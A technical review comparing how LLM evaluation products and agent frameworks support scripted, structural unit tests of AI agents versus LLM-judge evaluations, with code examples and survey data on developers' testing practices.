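2. The function runs the whole agent, with its real model and both tools, while DeepEval records the trace.
3. A second model, the judge, reads the trace and returns a score with a reason.
4. `assert_test` compares the score with 0.7 and fails the test if the score is lower.

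The code has a test function and an assertion, like any unit test, but it performs an evaluation. Compare it with a real unit test of the update tool:

```python
def test_update_customer():
    update_customer("C-77", "555 0142")
    assert database["C-77"].phone == "555 0142"
```

If this second test fails, the developer should look at the tool or its database. If the first fails, the cause could be the agent's model, the harness, either tool or the judge. The first test could also pass when it shouldn't, for example if the agent stored 555 0124 and the judge missed the swapped digits and gave the run a score of 0.8.

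DeepEval doesn't require a live model in the agent. In the first full example in its guide, the "agent" is a function that always returns the same sentence about the value of pi, and a judge grades it. Unlike in a test with a scripted model and an exact assertion, the verdict can vary even though the behaviour is fixed. A developer could replace the function with an agent that uses a scripted model, but would have to write the scripted model first.

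A test case that scores close to the threshold can pass on one run and fail on the next. DeepEval lets developers mark such a test case as "flaky", so that a failure produces a warning instead of blocking the release. This is reasonable for a check on tone, but it would be a mistake for the check on the phone number, because it would let through the failures that test was written to catch.

A few of DeepEval's metrics need no judge. For agents that speak on the phone, DeepEval calculates responsiveness and turn-taking from the audio and its timing, so the same recording always gets the same score. DeepEval's *LLM Tracing* shows that test cases also have fields for the tools the agent called and the tools it should have called. Code can compare these two lists exactly.

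### Grading one component of a full run

DeepEval's "component-level evaluation" sounds closer to unit testing. The developer marks a function in the agent with `@observe` and attaches a metric to it. Each call to the function creates a span, which DeepEval grades separately from the final answer.

DeepEval's *Component-Level LLM Evaluation* demonstrates this with a small program that answers questions from documents. One function returns a few hardcoded pieces of text instead of searching documents. A second function sends that text and the user's question to a live model, GPT-4o, and a metric grades the answer's relevance. The program runs from the start for each golden. Confident AI describes its hosted platform as working the same way, with the application running once per golden.

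This is step-level scoring, and it doesn't isolate the component. If the developer attaches a metric to `update_customer` and the model never calls that tool, the metric has no span to grade. The test needs a separate check that the call took place.

The developer also has to add a line of code to the function to send its input and output to DeepEval. Suppose `update_customer` sends the number it received and then drops the last digit while reformatting it. The metric would grade the correct number even though the database would hold the wrong one.

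A developer can get closer to a unit test by calling one marked function directly, since DeepEval treats the outermost marked call as the whole trace. For a tool that doesn't call a model, though, an ordinary assertion is cheaper and more reliable than a metric that uses an LLM judge.

The component-level guide covers only single exchanges, so it doesn't cover BMW's tyre-booking conversation. For longer chains of steps, DeepEval's *Trajectory-Based Evaluation* describes metrics that grade the full trace on criteria such as whether the agent followed its plan and avoided unnecessary steps. These metrics can show that an agent took a poor route to a correct answer, but they don't isolate individual parts.

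### Opik's pytest tests and their successor

Opik is an exception because it has a decorator, a label that a programmer puts above a function to change how it behaves. According to Comet's *llm_unit*, when a developer puts `llm_unit` above a pytest function, Opik logs the test's name, inputs and result as an experiment. The decorator doesn't call a model, replace one or grade anything.

The author of such a test therefore decides what it runs. Comet's *PyTest Integration*, which uses a phone-call summariser as its example, recommends mixing traditional unit tests, tests with mocked model calls and tests with real ones. It also suggests running the expensive tests only locally or selectively. Opik keeps the results of all three kinds in one place, along with traces of what the program did.

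Kohl and colleagues were right that Opik had pytest-based unit tests. But the structural testing relied on pytest and the developer's own mocks, and it would have worked just as well without Opik.

Comet's documentation now describes Test Suites in place of the pytest integration, and it is unclear whether Comet still supports `llm_unit`. Comet justifies the change by arguing that a developer can't tell what to fix from a "usefulness" score of 0.6, but can see from an ordinary software test which rule the program broke. In a Test Suite, the developer writes such rules in plain English, and an LLM judge decides whether each response satisfies them.

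Comet's *Building Test Suites* gives the example of a support assistant that is asked "Can I use this with Kubernetes?" and given a document that mentions only Docker and serverless functions. The two rules for this question are that the response must not claim Kubernetes is supported and must acknowledge that the information isn't available. Three more rules apply to the whole suite. One of them limits responses to three sentences, and a few lines of code could check that more reliably than a judge.

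A run passes only if it satisfies all five rules, so small errors by the judge add up. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects each satisfied rule 3% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect response would then fail 14% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵). Opik lets developers run each question several times and set how many runs must pass. In the example, two of three runs must pass, which would reduce wrong failures to about 5%.

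The judge receives only the input and output that the developer's code returns. In the phone-number test, it would check a rule such as "the agent stored 555 0142" against the agent's reply unless the developer added the tool calls to the output. A failed rule also locates the fault less precisely than Comet suggests. If a response isn't based on the document, the search may have returned the wrong document, the harness may have dropped the right one, or the model may have ignored it.

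Comet suggests asking an AI coding assistant to change the prompt and rerun the suite until it passes. The agent can then pass by luck, since an agent with a 20% chance of passing the suite on each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. As with AWS's travel agent, a fair test of the final version would use new questions.

### LangSmith's assertions and recordings

LangSmith has a pytest plugin much like Opik's old one. The developer labels a test function and writes ordinary assertions, and LangSmith records the results. It also traces the calls made during the test, but the assertions in LangChain's *How to run evaluations with pytest* check a function's return value, not the trace. To check the arguments passed to the update tool, the developer would have to look in the database or make the agent return them.

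Two of LangChain's example tests show how exact assertions can reject correct answers from a live model. Both send the request "Get all users from the customers table" to the same function, which uses a model to write database queries. One test requires the reply to be exactly `SELECT * FROM customers;`, and the other requires the same query without the semicolon. A model that always gave the same answer would fail at least one of these tests, although both queries are correct.

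The plugin also has looser checks, such as a limit on how far the reply's meaning may be from the expected answer. But if the developer asks for a distance without setting a limit, LangSmith logs the number and the test passes no matter how large the distance is.

LangSmith can also save the responses to all web requests on disk and reuse them in later runs, which is more important for structural testing. Of the products in the table, this is the only documented way to keep the model's responses fixed while the harness runs. LangChain's separate framework for building agents includes stand-in models.

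By default, the recordings include more than calls to the agent's model. If an LLM judge grades the test, LangSmith also replays the judge's old verdict when the judge receives the same request. If the update tool calls a web service, LangSmith can replay the service's old response without changing any record. For the same reason, Chawla and Koul's comparison tests detected no faults.

Developers can avoid this by listing only the model provider's address for recording, so the update tool actually runs. A test of malformed arguments still needs a handwritten response, unless a live run happened to produce one.

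### Promptfoo's checks on the trace

Promptfoo is the strongest of these products at checking recorded steps. In the format of Promptfoo's *Tracing*, the phone-number test could contain:

```yaml
assert:
  - type: trajectory:tool-sequence
    value:
      steps: [get_customer, update_customer]
  - type: trajectory:tool-args-match
    value:
      name: update_customer
      args: {id: "C-77", phone: "555 0142"}
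```

The first check requires the two calls in that order, and the second requires the right identifier and number. Neither uses a judge. Other checks count spans, limit their duration or look for errors, and developers can write their own checks in JavaScript with access to every span.

In one of Promptfoo's examples, an agent should look up two orders at the same time. For some types of agent, Promptfoo labels each tool span with the number of the model call that requested it, so a short script can check that both lookups have the same number. Counting model calls can't show whether the lookups were simultaneous, because the agent normally makes another call to write its answer.

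Promptfoo's trajectory checks recognise several naming schemes for tool calls, so they are less likely to miss a call. Its simpler span checks match exact attribute names, so a check that the agent never called a certain tool can wrongly pass if the trace uses other names.

Missing traces are another risk. If Promptfoo's trace receiver can't start, the evaluation continues without traces unless the developer has set it to stop. Promptfoo can also reuse an agent's saved response, and in at least one case this skips the agent's model calls. A check that the agent made no more than three model calls would then pass without testing anything. Promptfoo advises turning off saved responses for such checks.

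All this still requires running the agent. The developer supplies a function that starts it, which could start a copy with a scripted model instead, but Promptfoo's tracing guide doesn't describe this setup.

### Langfuse and Phoenix

Langfuse moved towards step-level scoring after the survey. Its October 2025 guide showed how to run pytest tests after every code change, using a key for OpenAI's live models (Langfuse, 2025). At that time, Langfuse's built-in LLM judge could grade only whole traces. Since February 2026, it has also been able to grade individual model calls, document searches and tool calls, according to Langfuse (2026).

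Developers can use these grades to block a release. Langfuse's *Experiments in CI/CD* describes running the application on a stored dataset, scoring the outputs and raising a `RegressionError` if a score violates the threshold. As in DeepEval, the error looks like an ordinary test failure but means that a score has dropped.

For exact checks, a team can have Promptfoo fetch its traces from Langfuse. This requires a recent version of Langfuse's recording software, because older versions can take up to ten minutes to make new spans available, which is too long for a test to wait.

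The evidence on what Phoenix could do is indirect and inconclusive, because it comes from a guide to Arize AX, another Arize product. *Agent Trajectory Evaluations*, which predates the survey, explains how to export recorded spans to Python, select the model calls that requested tools, and score the path the agent took. A developer could also check the exported spans with ordinary assertions.

### What the companies mean by "unit test"

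In DeepEval's documentation, a "unit test" usually tests one example from a dataset, rather than a piece of code as in ordinary programming. DeepEval's *Regression Testing LLM Systems in CI/CD* treats each row of an evaluation dataset as a unit test case, so a "unit test" can run an entire agent. The documentation also includes tests of a deployed system that the tester can't see inside, and tests that place real calls to a voice agent.

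DeepEval also uses "unit tests" to mean tests that stop a release when a metric falls below its threshold, whereas its `evaluate()` function only collects the results. Langfuse's October 2025 guide similarly names the step that runs its tests "Run LLM unit tests", and Comet advertises Test Suites as "Unit & Regression Testing".

LangChain has moved away from the term "unit test". Its older guide, *Unit Tests*, used a decorator named `@unit` for the same database-query test that the current guide calls an evaluation. LangChain now lists `@unit` as a legacy feature. Splunk, a monitoring company outside the survey, keeps the term in *Run Experiments in Unit Tests* but concedes that such tests "lean more towards integration level tests" because they run the application with an LLM.

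Splunk's tests pass or fail on an average score, which makes them even less like unit tests. An agent that scores 1 on 18 tasks and 0 on two averages 0.9, so it passes at a threshold of 0.85 despite failing two customers completely.

A developer comparing products can ignore the label and check in the example code whether the test needs a key for a model provider and whether its last line compares a score or a value. Needing a key isn't conclusive, since a test that replays recordings needs one for its first run.

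"Coverage" is nearly as ambiguous. Comet says that a team's "test coverage compounds" as it adds failures from real use, meaning that the tests cover more situations, not more lines of code. In March 2026, Bhardwaj listed DeepEval and Promptfoo as having neither coverage metrics nor mutation testing. Bhardwaj's own tool competes with them, but their documentation gives no reason to doubt the comparison on this point. Teams that use pytest can run coverage.py alongside any of these products. With a live model, though, the coverage figure may change from run to run, because the model's responses determine which branches the harness takes.

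### Was the survey right?

The survey claimed that, apart from Opik, these products offered nothing deeper than acceptance-level tests. The table shows whether that claim holds. Grading a single tool call counts as a deeper test, even when the whole agent has to run first.

| Product | When the survey was written | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEval | Wrong, because it could already grade single components | Wrong, though it still has no scripted model |
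| Langfuse | Right about its built-in judge, but it already supported tests in pytest | Out of date since February 2026 |
| LangSmith | Probably wrong, because it had pytest tests and recorded responses | Wrong |
| Phoenix | Unclear | Unclear |
| Weave | Unclear | Unclear |
| Opik | Right to mention its unit tests, but wrong to treat them as unique | Test Suites, its main testing feature, are acceptance-level evaluations |

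The dates are most certain for DeepEval and Langfuse. Confident AI documented component-level evaluation in 2025, before the survey. An older LangChain reference page, *unit*, describes LangSmith's pytest decorator with recorded responses, and the page also appears to predate the survey.

Promptfoo would have been a clearer counterexample than any of the six. According to the change history beside its *OpenTelemetry Tracing Example*, its developers had added assertions on traces by the summer of 2025, several months before Kohl and colleagues looked at the tools. These assertions do much the same job as those in Kohl and colleagues' phone-number test.

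## What open-source frameworks and libraries offer

A framework for building agents contains the agent loop, so its developers can easily let users swap the real model for a scripted one. Several frameworks do this, including AutoGen. In their survey, Kohl and colleagues named four free tools (Strands Agents, AutoGen, MLflow and Ragas) and concluded that all four offered traces but no tests deeper than acceptance level.

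The table compares those tools, and some that the survey left out, on the four questions. "Not checked" means that the tool may or may not have the feature.

| Framework | Replace the model | Run one component alone | Exact checks on recorded steps | Report code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents | None found for users | Yes, for tools | Yes | None found |
| AutoGen | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
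| Microsoft Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor | None found | Not checked | Yes | None found |
| MLflow, Ragas | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Pydantic AI | Yes | In pytest | Yes | None found |
| LangChain | Yes | In pytest | Yes | None found |
| Google's ADK | Not checked | Not checked | Yes | Not checked |
| LangGraph, OpenAI Agents SDK, LiveKit Agents, Inspect | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

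### AutoGen's replay client

AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents that work together, includes a scripted model called `ReplayChatCompletionClient`. According to Microsoft's *autogen_ext.models.replay*, the developer supplies a list of responses, either as plain text or as complete result objects, and the client returns them in order. If the agent requests more responses than the list contains, the client raises the error "No more mock responses available". Calling `reset()` returns the client to the start of the list.

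The client predates the survey by a year. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.models*, the reference for a development version of AutoGen, listed it in November 2024. Microsoft launched the stable version 0.4 on 17 January 2025 with the post *AutoGen reimagined* (2025).

The verdict on AutoGen in Kohl and colleagues' survey was wrong. Their method combines traces, a scripted model and assertions. They credited AutoGen with traces, AutoGen's reference documentation included a scripted model, and any Python developer can write assertions in pytest. AutoGen had no counterpart to the `Expect` class in Kohl's toolkit, as far as its reference pages show, but the survey did not require one.

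### Microsoft's newer framework

Microsoft (2025) published instructions for a preview of Agent Framework on 1 October 2025, six weeks before the last access date in the survey's web citations. Developers who move to it from AutoGen seem to lose the ready-made scripted model. In Python, they can write their own by extending the `BaseChatClient` class (codehalwell, *Microsoft Agent Framework (Python)*, an independent guide).

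The situation in C# is similar. The developers of Needlr, an independent library that extends Agent Framework, needed a scripted model for their tests. Needlr's *ADR-0002 ScriptedChatClient Build Decision* reports that Microsoft's packages didn't include one. Microsoft's programmers had written a `TestChatClient` for their own tests, but other developers couldn't install it as part of any package. Needlr's developers and users kept writing much the same stand-in, so the project decided to build a shared one and to reconsider if Microsoft released an equivalent. The developers hadn't finished the shared version when they wrote the record.

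Microsoft's *Unit Testing with Semantic Kernel* (2024), an earlier post about an older library, recommended replacing the request to the model with a simulation in this kind of test.

Agent Framework does have exact checks on tool calls. In the notation of Microsoft's *Evaluation*, the phone-number test could be:

```python
results = await evaluate_agent(
    agent=service_agent,
    queries=["My new phone number is 555 0142."],
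    expected_tool_calls=[
        ExpectedToolCall("update_customer", {"phone": "555 0142"})],
    evaluators=LocalEvaluator(tool_call_args_match),
    num_repetitions=3)

for r in results:
    r.assert_passed()
```

The check passes if the agent called `update_customer` with at least the listed argument, so the developer doesn't have to list the customer identifier. Kohl and colleagues' phone-number test uses a similar check.

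Microsoft's description of `LocalEvaluator` as running "without API calls" applies only to the grading, because `evaluate_agent` first runs the agent on every query, normally with its real model. The last line fails the test if any of the three runs failed, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of runs would fail the test 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

Developers can also write their own checks, but one of Microsoft's examples is a poor one to copy. It divides the number of tool calls by the number of available tools and passes any score of at least 0.5. If the phone-number agent has two tools and stops after looking up the customer, it scores 0.5 and passes without updating anything. codehalwell notes that the evaluation module was still marked experimental in version 1.2.2.

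### Simulated tools in Strands Agents

Amazon's framework, Strands Agents, also has a mock model. In *docs*, a request to the project's documentation team, hfurkanbozkurt pointed out that it was among the TypeScript version's test fixtures and that no guide explained it to users. The request was for a guide to simulating text, tool calls and errors without a provider's credentials. Developers can build their own mock model through the documented interface for custom models. According to Strands Agents, they can also call an agent's tools directly, without a model, and test its memory with a store that keeps everything in a local file.

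The project's main addition since the survey replaces the tools instead of the model. AWS News' *ToolSimulator* (2026) dates the announcement to 20 April 2026. The developer defines a tool's name, arguments and description but leaves its body empty:

```python
@tool_simulator.tool(
    share_state_id="customers",
    initial_state_description="Customer C-77 has the number 555 0100.",
    output_schema=UpdateResult)
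def update_customer(id: str, phone: str) -> dict:
    """Store a customer's new phone number."""
    pass
```

When the agent calls this tool, a second language model generates a suitable result from the description, the arguments and the earlier calls. Several tools can share one history, so a later lookup should return the new number. This saves developers from writing test data, whereas in BMW's firewall test someone had to prepare the data that a faulty account would return.

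Simulation suits early trials of an agent whose tools don't exist yet. It works poorly for regression tests, because the same call can return a different result each time. By design, the simulated results match the format the developer specified, so testing how the harness handles malformed results requires a different stand-in for the tool.

In long tests, the simulator can also lose updates the agent has made. According to Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, it keeps only the last 20 calls in each shared history by default. The initial description stays in every prompt, so if the agent updates the phone number and then makes 20 more calls to tools in the same group, the prompt will contain the old number but not the update. A lookup may then return the old number, 555 0100, and the agent will appear to have failed. Developers can raise the limit.

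The simulator's history is useful for exact checks, because it contains the arguments of every call it remembers:

```python
calls = tool_simulator.get_state("customers")["previous_calls"]
assert calls[-1]["tool_name"] == "update_customer"
assert calls[-1]["parameters"]["phone"] == "555 0142"
```

These assertions don't use a judge, although the agent still runs with a live model. Strands can also keep finished spans in memory, where a test can read them immediately.

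The trajectory evaluator in Strands Agents includes functions for exact, in-order and any-order matching. In the Strands example, the developer writes a rubric in plain English that tells the evaluator to use these functions. The functions compute their results exactly, but how those results affect the score apparently depends on a language model, which makes the score less predictable. For a regression test, calling the matching function directly would be safer.

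### Pydantic AI's two stand-ins

Of the frameworks checked here, Pydantic AI, a Python framework that the survey doesn't mention, has the most complete support for scripted tests. Pydantic's *Testing* recommends pytest, two kinds of stand-in model, and an `override` command that replaces an agent's model, tools or other dependencies during a test. It also recommends the setting `ALLOW_MODEL_REQUESTS=False`, which blocks requests to real models. A test then fails if the developer forgot to replace its model, instead of running up a bill. The setting probably wouldn't stop a tool that contacts a provider through another library.

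The simpler stand-in, `TestModel`, needs no script. By default it calls every tool the agent has, then returns a summary of the results. Pydantic's *Testing and Evals*, an early version of the guide, explains that `TestModel` contains no AI and uses ordinary code to read each tool's definition and make up arguments of the right type. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in London on 28 November 2024, and `TestModel` requests the weather in "a" on 1 January 2024.

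Calling every tool is a quick way to find those that crash, but some may delete records or send emails, so the test needs a temporary database and harmless substitutes for outside services. A single run can also reach full tool coverage on Bhardwaj's measure even if the test checks none of the results.

In the example, the weather tool has one branch for past dates and a forecast branch for present and future dates. `TestModel` always makes up a date in the past, so the forecast branch never runs. Pydantic's solution is `FunctionModel`, which lets the developer write a function that computes each response. The function in the guide extracts the date from the user's request, 1 January 2032, so the forecast branch runs. The test will start failing on 2 January 2032, when the requested date will be in the past.

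`TestModel` also records which tools the harness offered to the model, as a short example from Pydantic shows. A test that checks this list would catch the hypothetical fault described earlier, in which the harness for AWS's travel agent leaves the budget calculator out of the prompt.

A test can check too much. The first example in Pydantic's guide compares the whole message history with an expected copy, including token counts and the names of the stand-in model. The expected messages in the current guide include a `model_id` field that wasn't in the August 2026 version. A test copied from the August version would probably fail after an upgrade, even though the agent would behave the same way. Checking only the tool calls and results that matter avoids this problem.

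### A complete scripted test

The following test runs simplified versions of BMW's two tools in Pydantic AI, with a scripted model:

```python
from pydantic_ai import (Agent, ModelResponse, RunContext, TextPart,
                         ToolCallPart, capture_run_messages, models)
from pydantic_ai.models.function import FunctionModel

models.ALLOW_MODEL_REQUESTS = False
agent = Agent(deps_type=dict)

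@agent.tool
def get_customer(ctx: RunContext[dict], name: str) -> str:
    return ctx.deps["ids"][name]

@agent.tool
def update_customer(ctx: RunContext[dict], id: str, phone: str) -> str:
    ctx.deps["phones"][id] = phone
    return f"{id} now has {phone}"

def script(messages, info):
    last = messages[-1].parts[-1]
    if len(messages) == 1:
        call = ToolCallPart("get_customer", {"name": "Ana Weber"})
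    elif len(messages) == 3:
        call = ToolCallPart("update_customer",
                            {"id": last.content, "phone": "555 0142"})
    else:
        return ModelResponse(parts=[TextPart(f"Done: {last.content}")])
    return ModelResponse(parts=[call])

def test_change_phone():
    db = {"ids": {"Ana Weber": "C-77"}, "phones": {"C-77": "555 0100"}}
    with capture_run_messages() as messages:
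        with agent.override(model=FunctionModel(script)):
            result = agent.run_sync("My new phone number is 555 0142.",
                                    deps=db)

    calls = [p.tool_name for m in messages for p in m.parts
             if p.part_kind == "tool-call"]
    assert calls == ["get_customer", "update_customer"]
    assert db["phones"]["C-77"] == "555 0142"
    assert result.output == "Done: C-77 now has 555 0142"
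```

A deployed agent would also name a real model, which `override` would replace during the test. The test runs as follows:

1. The harness passes the customer's message to `script`. There is only one message so far, so `script` requests the lookup.
2. The harness runs the real `get_customer` and adds its result, "C-77", to the conversation.
3. The conversation now has three messages: the request, the scripted response and the tool's result. `script` copies "C-77" from the result into its request for the update.
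4. The harness runs the real `update_customer`, which changes the number in the test database.
5. `script` repeats the tool's reply as the final answer, and the loop ends.

The first of the three assertions is the least useful. It checks the order of the tool calls, but the script's author chose that order, so it shows little more than that the harness got through the script. The second shows that the update tool stored the number, and the third shows that the harness returned the tool's result to the model. The table lists some faults and whether this test would catch them.

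| Fault | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The update tool drops the last digit | Yes | The database contains 555 014 |
| The update tool reports success but stores nothing | Yes | The database still contains 555 0100 |
| The harness loses the lookup's result | Yes | The script has no identifier to pass on |
| The real model would swap two digits | No | The script supplies the number |
| The agent's instructions are missing | No | The script never reads them |
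| The framework misreads a provider's response format | No | `FunctionModel` bypasses the code that parses it |

Kohl and colleagues' phone-number test would miss the second fault. The fifth fault occurs in this example, where the agent has no instructions and the test still passes.

A change elsewhere in the program can break such a test. Pydantic explains that a `FunctionModel` built from one ordinary function can't answer streamed requests, in which the model's reply arrives piece by piece. Some features, such as a listener that reacts to events during a run, make the framework stream every request. A developer who adds one also needs to write a streaming version of the test's script.

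An application team has reason to run this test after each upgrade of Pydantic AI, even though most of the harness in the test belongs to the framework, whose developers presumably test it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed 8,710 developer discussions in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* and found that version conflicts and similar incompatibilities affected more than 23% of projects. Of the challenges they identified, 25.6% were problems with deciding when a task should end, including endless loops, which a team can test for directly with a script that never stops requesting tools.

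### LangChain's stand-ins

LangChain, one of the most widely used agent frameworks, has included scripted models since an early version. The example in LangChain's *Fake LLM* scripts two responses, a request to run `print(2 + 2)` in Python and the final answer, 4. The survey covered LangSmith but not the LangChain framework.

LangChain's current stand-in for a real model in Python, `GenericFakeChatModel`, also returns scripted text and tool requests. LangChain had documented it by 8 November 2025, when rudaks (2025), a Korean blogger, reproduced the instructions. That was before the survey's access date of 14 November.

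The stand-in model doesn't work with a tool-using agent straight away. When a developer creates an agent with tools, LangChain calls a method named `bind_tools` to give the model the tool definitions, and the stand-in doesn't have that method. LangChain tells developers to add one that ignores the definitions and returns the model unchanged. This takes three lines, but the test then can't detect if the harness offered the model the wrong tools.

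LangChain's worked example has the same gap as the Munich test. A user asks for the weather in Tokyo, and the script requests `get_weather` for Tokyo, then answers, "It is 72°F and sunny in Tokyo." The test checks for a single tool request, the name `get_weather` and the word "Tokyo" in the final answer. The script supplies all three, so the test would still pass if `get_weather` returned the weather for London. Pydantic's example avoids the problem by building the final answer from the tool's result.

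In LangChain's memory example, the user says they live in Sydney and later asks for the local time. A scripted answer would be the same whatever the harness sent, so the test has to check that the second request includes the first message.

The JavaScript version has a better stand-in, `fakeModel`. It accepts tool definitions without extra code, can raise an error at a chosen turn, and records the messages and options it receives. LangChain's *testing* dates it to version 1.5 of the core package, while LangChain's *utils/testing* lists simpler stand-ins that go back to version 0.3. LangChain acknowledges that when an agent asks for an answer in a fixed format, `fakeModel` ignores the format and returns whatever the developer has set. A test therefore can't use that feature to find out how the agent handles an answer with a missing field.

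### When the script runs out

Scripted models differ in what they do when an agent makes more model calls than there are scripted responses. AutoGen's client and LangChain's `fakeModel` raise an error. LangChain's `FakeListChatModel`, a Python stand-in that returns plain text, starts again from the first response. Temporal, whose software keeps long-running programs going after failures, supplies a `FakeModel` for agents built with LangChain's Deep Agents library, and it also starts again from the first response.

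For most tests, raising an error when the scripted responses run out is better than starting the script again. If a fault makes the harness repeat each failed request once, an error will stop the test at the first extra call, whereas a script that starts again will keep supplying responses and the test may pass. Starting again is convenient for testing a limit on loops, because that test checks the number of calls.

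Temporal also supplies `MockTool`, which returns scripted results. Unlike Strands' simulator, it gives the same results every time, so it suits regression tests better.

Frameworks outside the survey have similar features. AG2, which grew out of AutoGen, has a `TestAgent` that temporarily replaces an agent's model with one that returns prepared messages (its page, *TestAgent*, was online in November 2025). A newer utility, described in AG2's *Testing*, scripts one response for each turn and can also simulate tools. Akka, a framework for distributed software, offers a `TestModelProvider`. Akka's *Testing the agent* presents tests with fixed responses and evaluations of the real model as complementary.

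AG2 also uses scripted responses in its evaluation suites, so the suites can run after every code change without a live model. They report pass rates, such as "100.0% (2/2)" for calling the weather tool in an example from AG2. When the responses are scripted, the pass rate doesn't measure how often a real model would choose the tool, so anyone reading the report needs to know whether the model was scripted or live.

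### How much of the verdict survives

The table gives the earliest dates found for the main features. A feature may be older than the date shown.

| Feature | Documented by | Compared with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen's replay client | November 2024 | Older |
| Pydantic AI's `TestModel`, `FunctionModel` and block on real requests | December 2024 | Older |
| Pydantic AI's replacement of an agent's tools | November 2025 | Older |
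| LangChain's `GenericFakeChatModel` | 8 November 2025 | Older |
| AG2's `TestAgent` | November 2025 | Older |
| Strands' tool simulator | April 2026 | Newer |
| LangChain's `fakeModel` for JavaScript | Version 1.5, date not found | Unclear |
| Agent Framework's checks on tool calls | Date not found | Unclear |

Kohl and colleagues' claim about four free tools is wrong about AutoGen and partly right about Strands Agents. Strands Agents users can test tools separately and make exact checks on a live run, but they still seem to have no ready-made scripted model. It is unclear whether the claim holds for MLflow and Ragas.

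Pydantic AI and LangChain aren't on the survey's list, so they don't contradict it, but they do contradict the broader claim in the paper's abstract that current testing approaches focus on acceptance-level evaluation. Pydantic had published a guide to scripted tests of agents about a year before the survey, and it separated those tests from evaluations of the model much as the paper does. The paper's case studies add something, since the frameworks' guides use toy examples, but several frameworks already offered scripted models for agents as an ordinary feature.

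The claim is best supported for code coverage, since none of the frameworks checked for this feature appears to report which parts of an agent's code the tests ran. Developers can run coverage.py alongside a scripted test, but they have to decide whether to count the framework's own code. BMW's report probably left that code out.

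## How developers test agents, and why products stop short

Several frameworks let developers script a model's responses, but few evaluation products help with this kind of test. Developers do structural testing anyway. Hasan and colleagues examined tests from 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them, and found that developers mostly test the ordinary code around the model, using techniques that long predate agents.

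### A sample of 759 tests

In June 2025, Hasan and colleagues searched GitHub for agent frameworks written in Python and kept those with at least 1,000 stars, two contributors and one test file. They then looked for projects that import one of these frameworks. Of 7,397 results, 439 remained after they removed copies, one-person projects, short-lived or inactive projects, and projects with fewer than two test files.

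The frameworks had 15,964 test functions and the applications had 110,891. The researchers drew random samples of 377 and 382, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points, and labelled them by hand. Each project contributed in proportion to its number of tests, so the results describe the typical test better than the typical team. Ten applications have about 70% of the application tests and should supply about 267 of the 382 sampled, leaving about 115 for the other 429 applications.

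The researchers described what each test targets using 13 component types, most of them from JaCaMo, an older model of multi-agent systems. The table gives the main results.

| Target of the test | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, parsers, databases and similar resources | 30% | 39% |
| The model and its planning | 5% | 5% |
| Prompts | About 1% | About 1% |
| The four most-tested types together | 65% | 76% |

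The four most-tested types are resources; workflows; outputs and monitoring; and limits such as timeouts and access controls. According to the paper's abstract, tools and workflows alone take over 70% of testing effort, but the detailed results come near that figure only when all four types are counted. The labels also involved some judgement, as two researchers who independently labelled part of the sample at first agreed only moderately about what each test was testing.

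Earlier research that Hasan and colleagues cite found that 24–30% of testing effort in ordinary machine-learning projects goes to the model. The lower figure for agents doesn't necessarily mean that developers are neglecting the model, since most of them use one that another company trained, while teams that train their own can change it when a test fails.

The 1% for prompts is more worrying, because developers write the prompts themselves and a provider's model update can stop them from working. Hasan and colleagues recommend keeping a set of prompts with expected results and rerunning them on each new model, which is a live evaluation.

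### Old techniques and a test that grades itself

| Technique | Frameworks | Applications | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running one test with many inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% | 9.0% |
| Replacing a dependency with a stand-in | 23.9% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Checking the calls made to a stand-in | 14.5% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Checking how the code handles errors | 27.4% | 22.9% | 8.1% |
| Setting the model's temperature to 0 or close to it | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
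| DeepEval | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |

The figures for ordinary software come from separate studies with different samples, so small differences mean little. Still, agent developers clearly make heavy use of stand-ins. In one example from Hasan and colleagues, a test uses a saved response instead of sending a web request to OpenAI's embedding service, which turns text into lists of numbers. The test then checks that the function under test returns a non-empty list. This structural test needs only pytest and a general mocking tool.

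The 1.1% for DeepEval amounts to four tests. One checks an agent that retrieves résumés, using an LLM judge to decide whether the answer names the right company and no other. One line of code could check that the answer names the right company. Checking that it names no other is a better use of a judge, because the developer can't list every other company the agent might name.

Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers who don't use DeepEval either don't know about it, find it hard to learn, or object to the cost, delay and unreliability of LLM judges. They cite a benchmark in which a leading reasoning model cost nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the researchers call for interviews with developers to find the reasons.

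Some tests in test folders run a live agent instead of checking structure. One sets the temperature to 0 and tells the agent to call a tool twice in parallel, then answer "success" if the tool's output contains certain headers and "error" if it doesn't. The test only checks that the answer doesn't contain the word "error". This leaves the agent to grade its own work, and the test would pass even if the agent returned an empty reply or answered "success" without calling the tool. Checking the trace for two tool calls would be more reliable.

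### Evaluations outside the test files

Hasan and colleagues counted only functions whose names begin with `test_`, in files named the same way. Their figures exclude evaluations that a team keeps in a script such as `run_benchmark.py` or on a vendor's website.

For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed the code, documentation, settings and tests of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026.

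| Kind of testing | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
| Tests against prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

Half the projects have some form of evaluation, while DeepEval appears in about 1% of test functions. These figures are compatible because Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a project had a kind of test, so a project with one evaluation script counts the same as a project with a thousand. They also used a language model to help find relevant files and didn't measure how often their reviewers agreed, so small differences between the percentages aren't meaningful.

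Many of the security tests are structural tests of harness code. Browser Use, for example, checks that its agent can't reach a forbidden website through a URL containing login details. Gemini-CLI also has evaluations that use step-level scoring to check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools.

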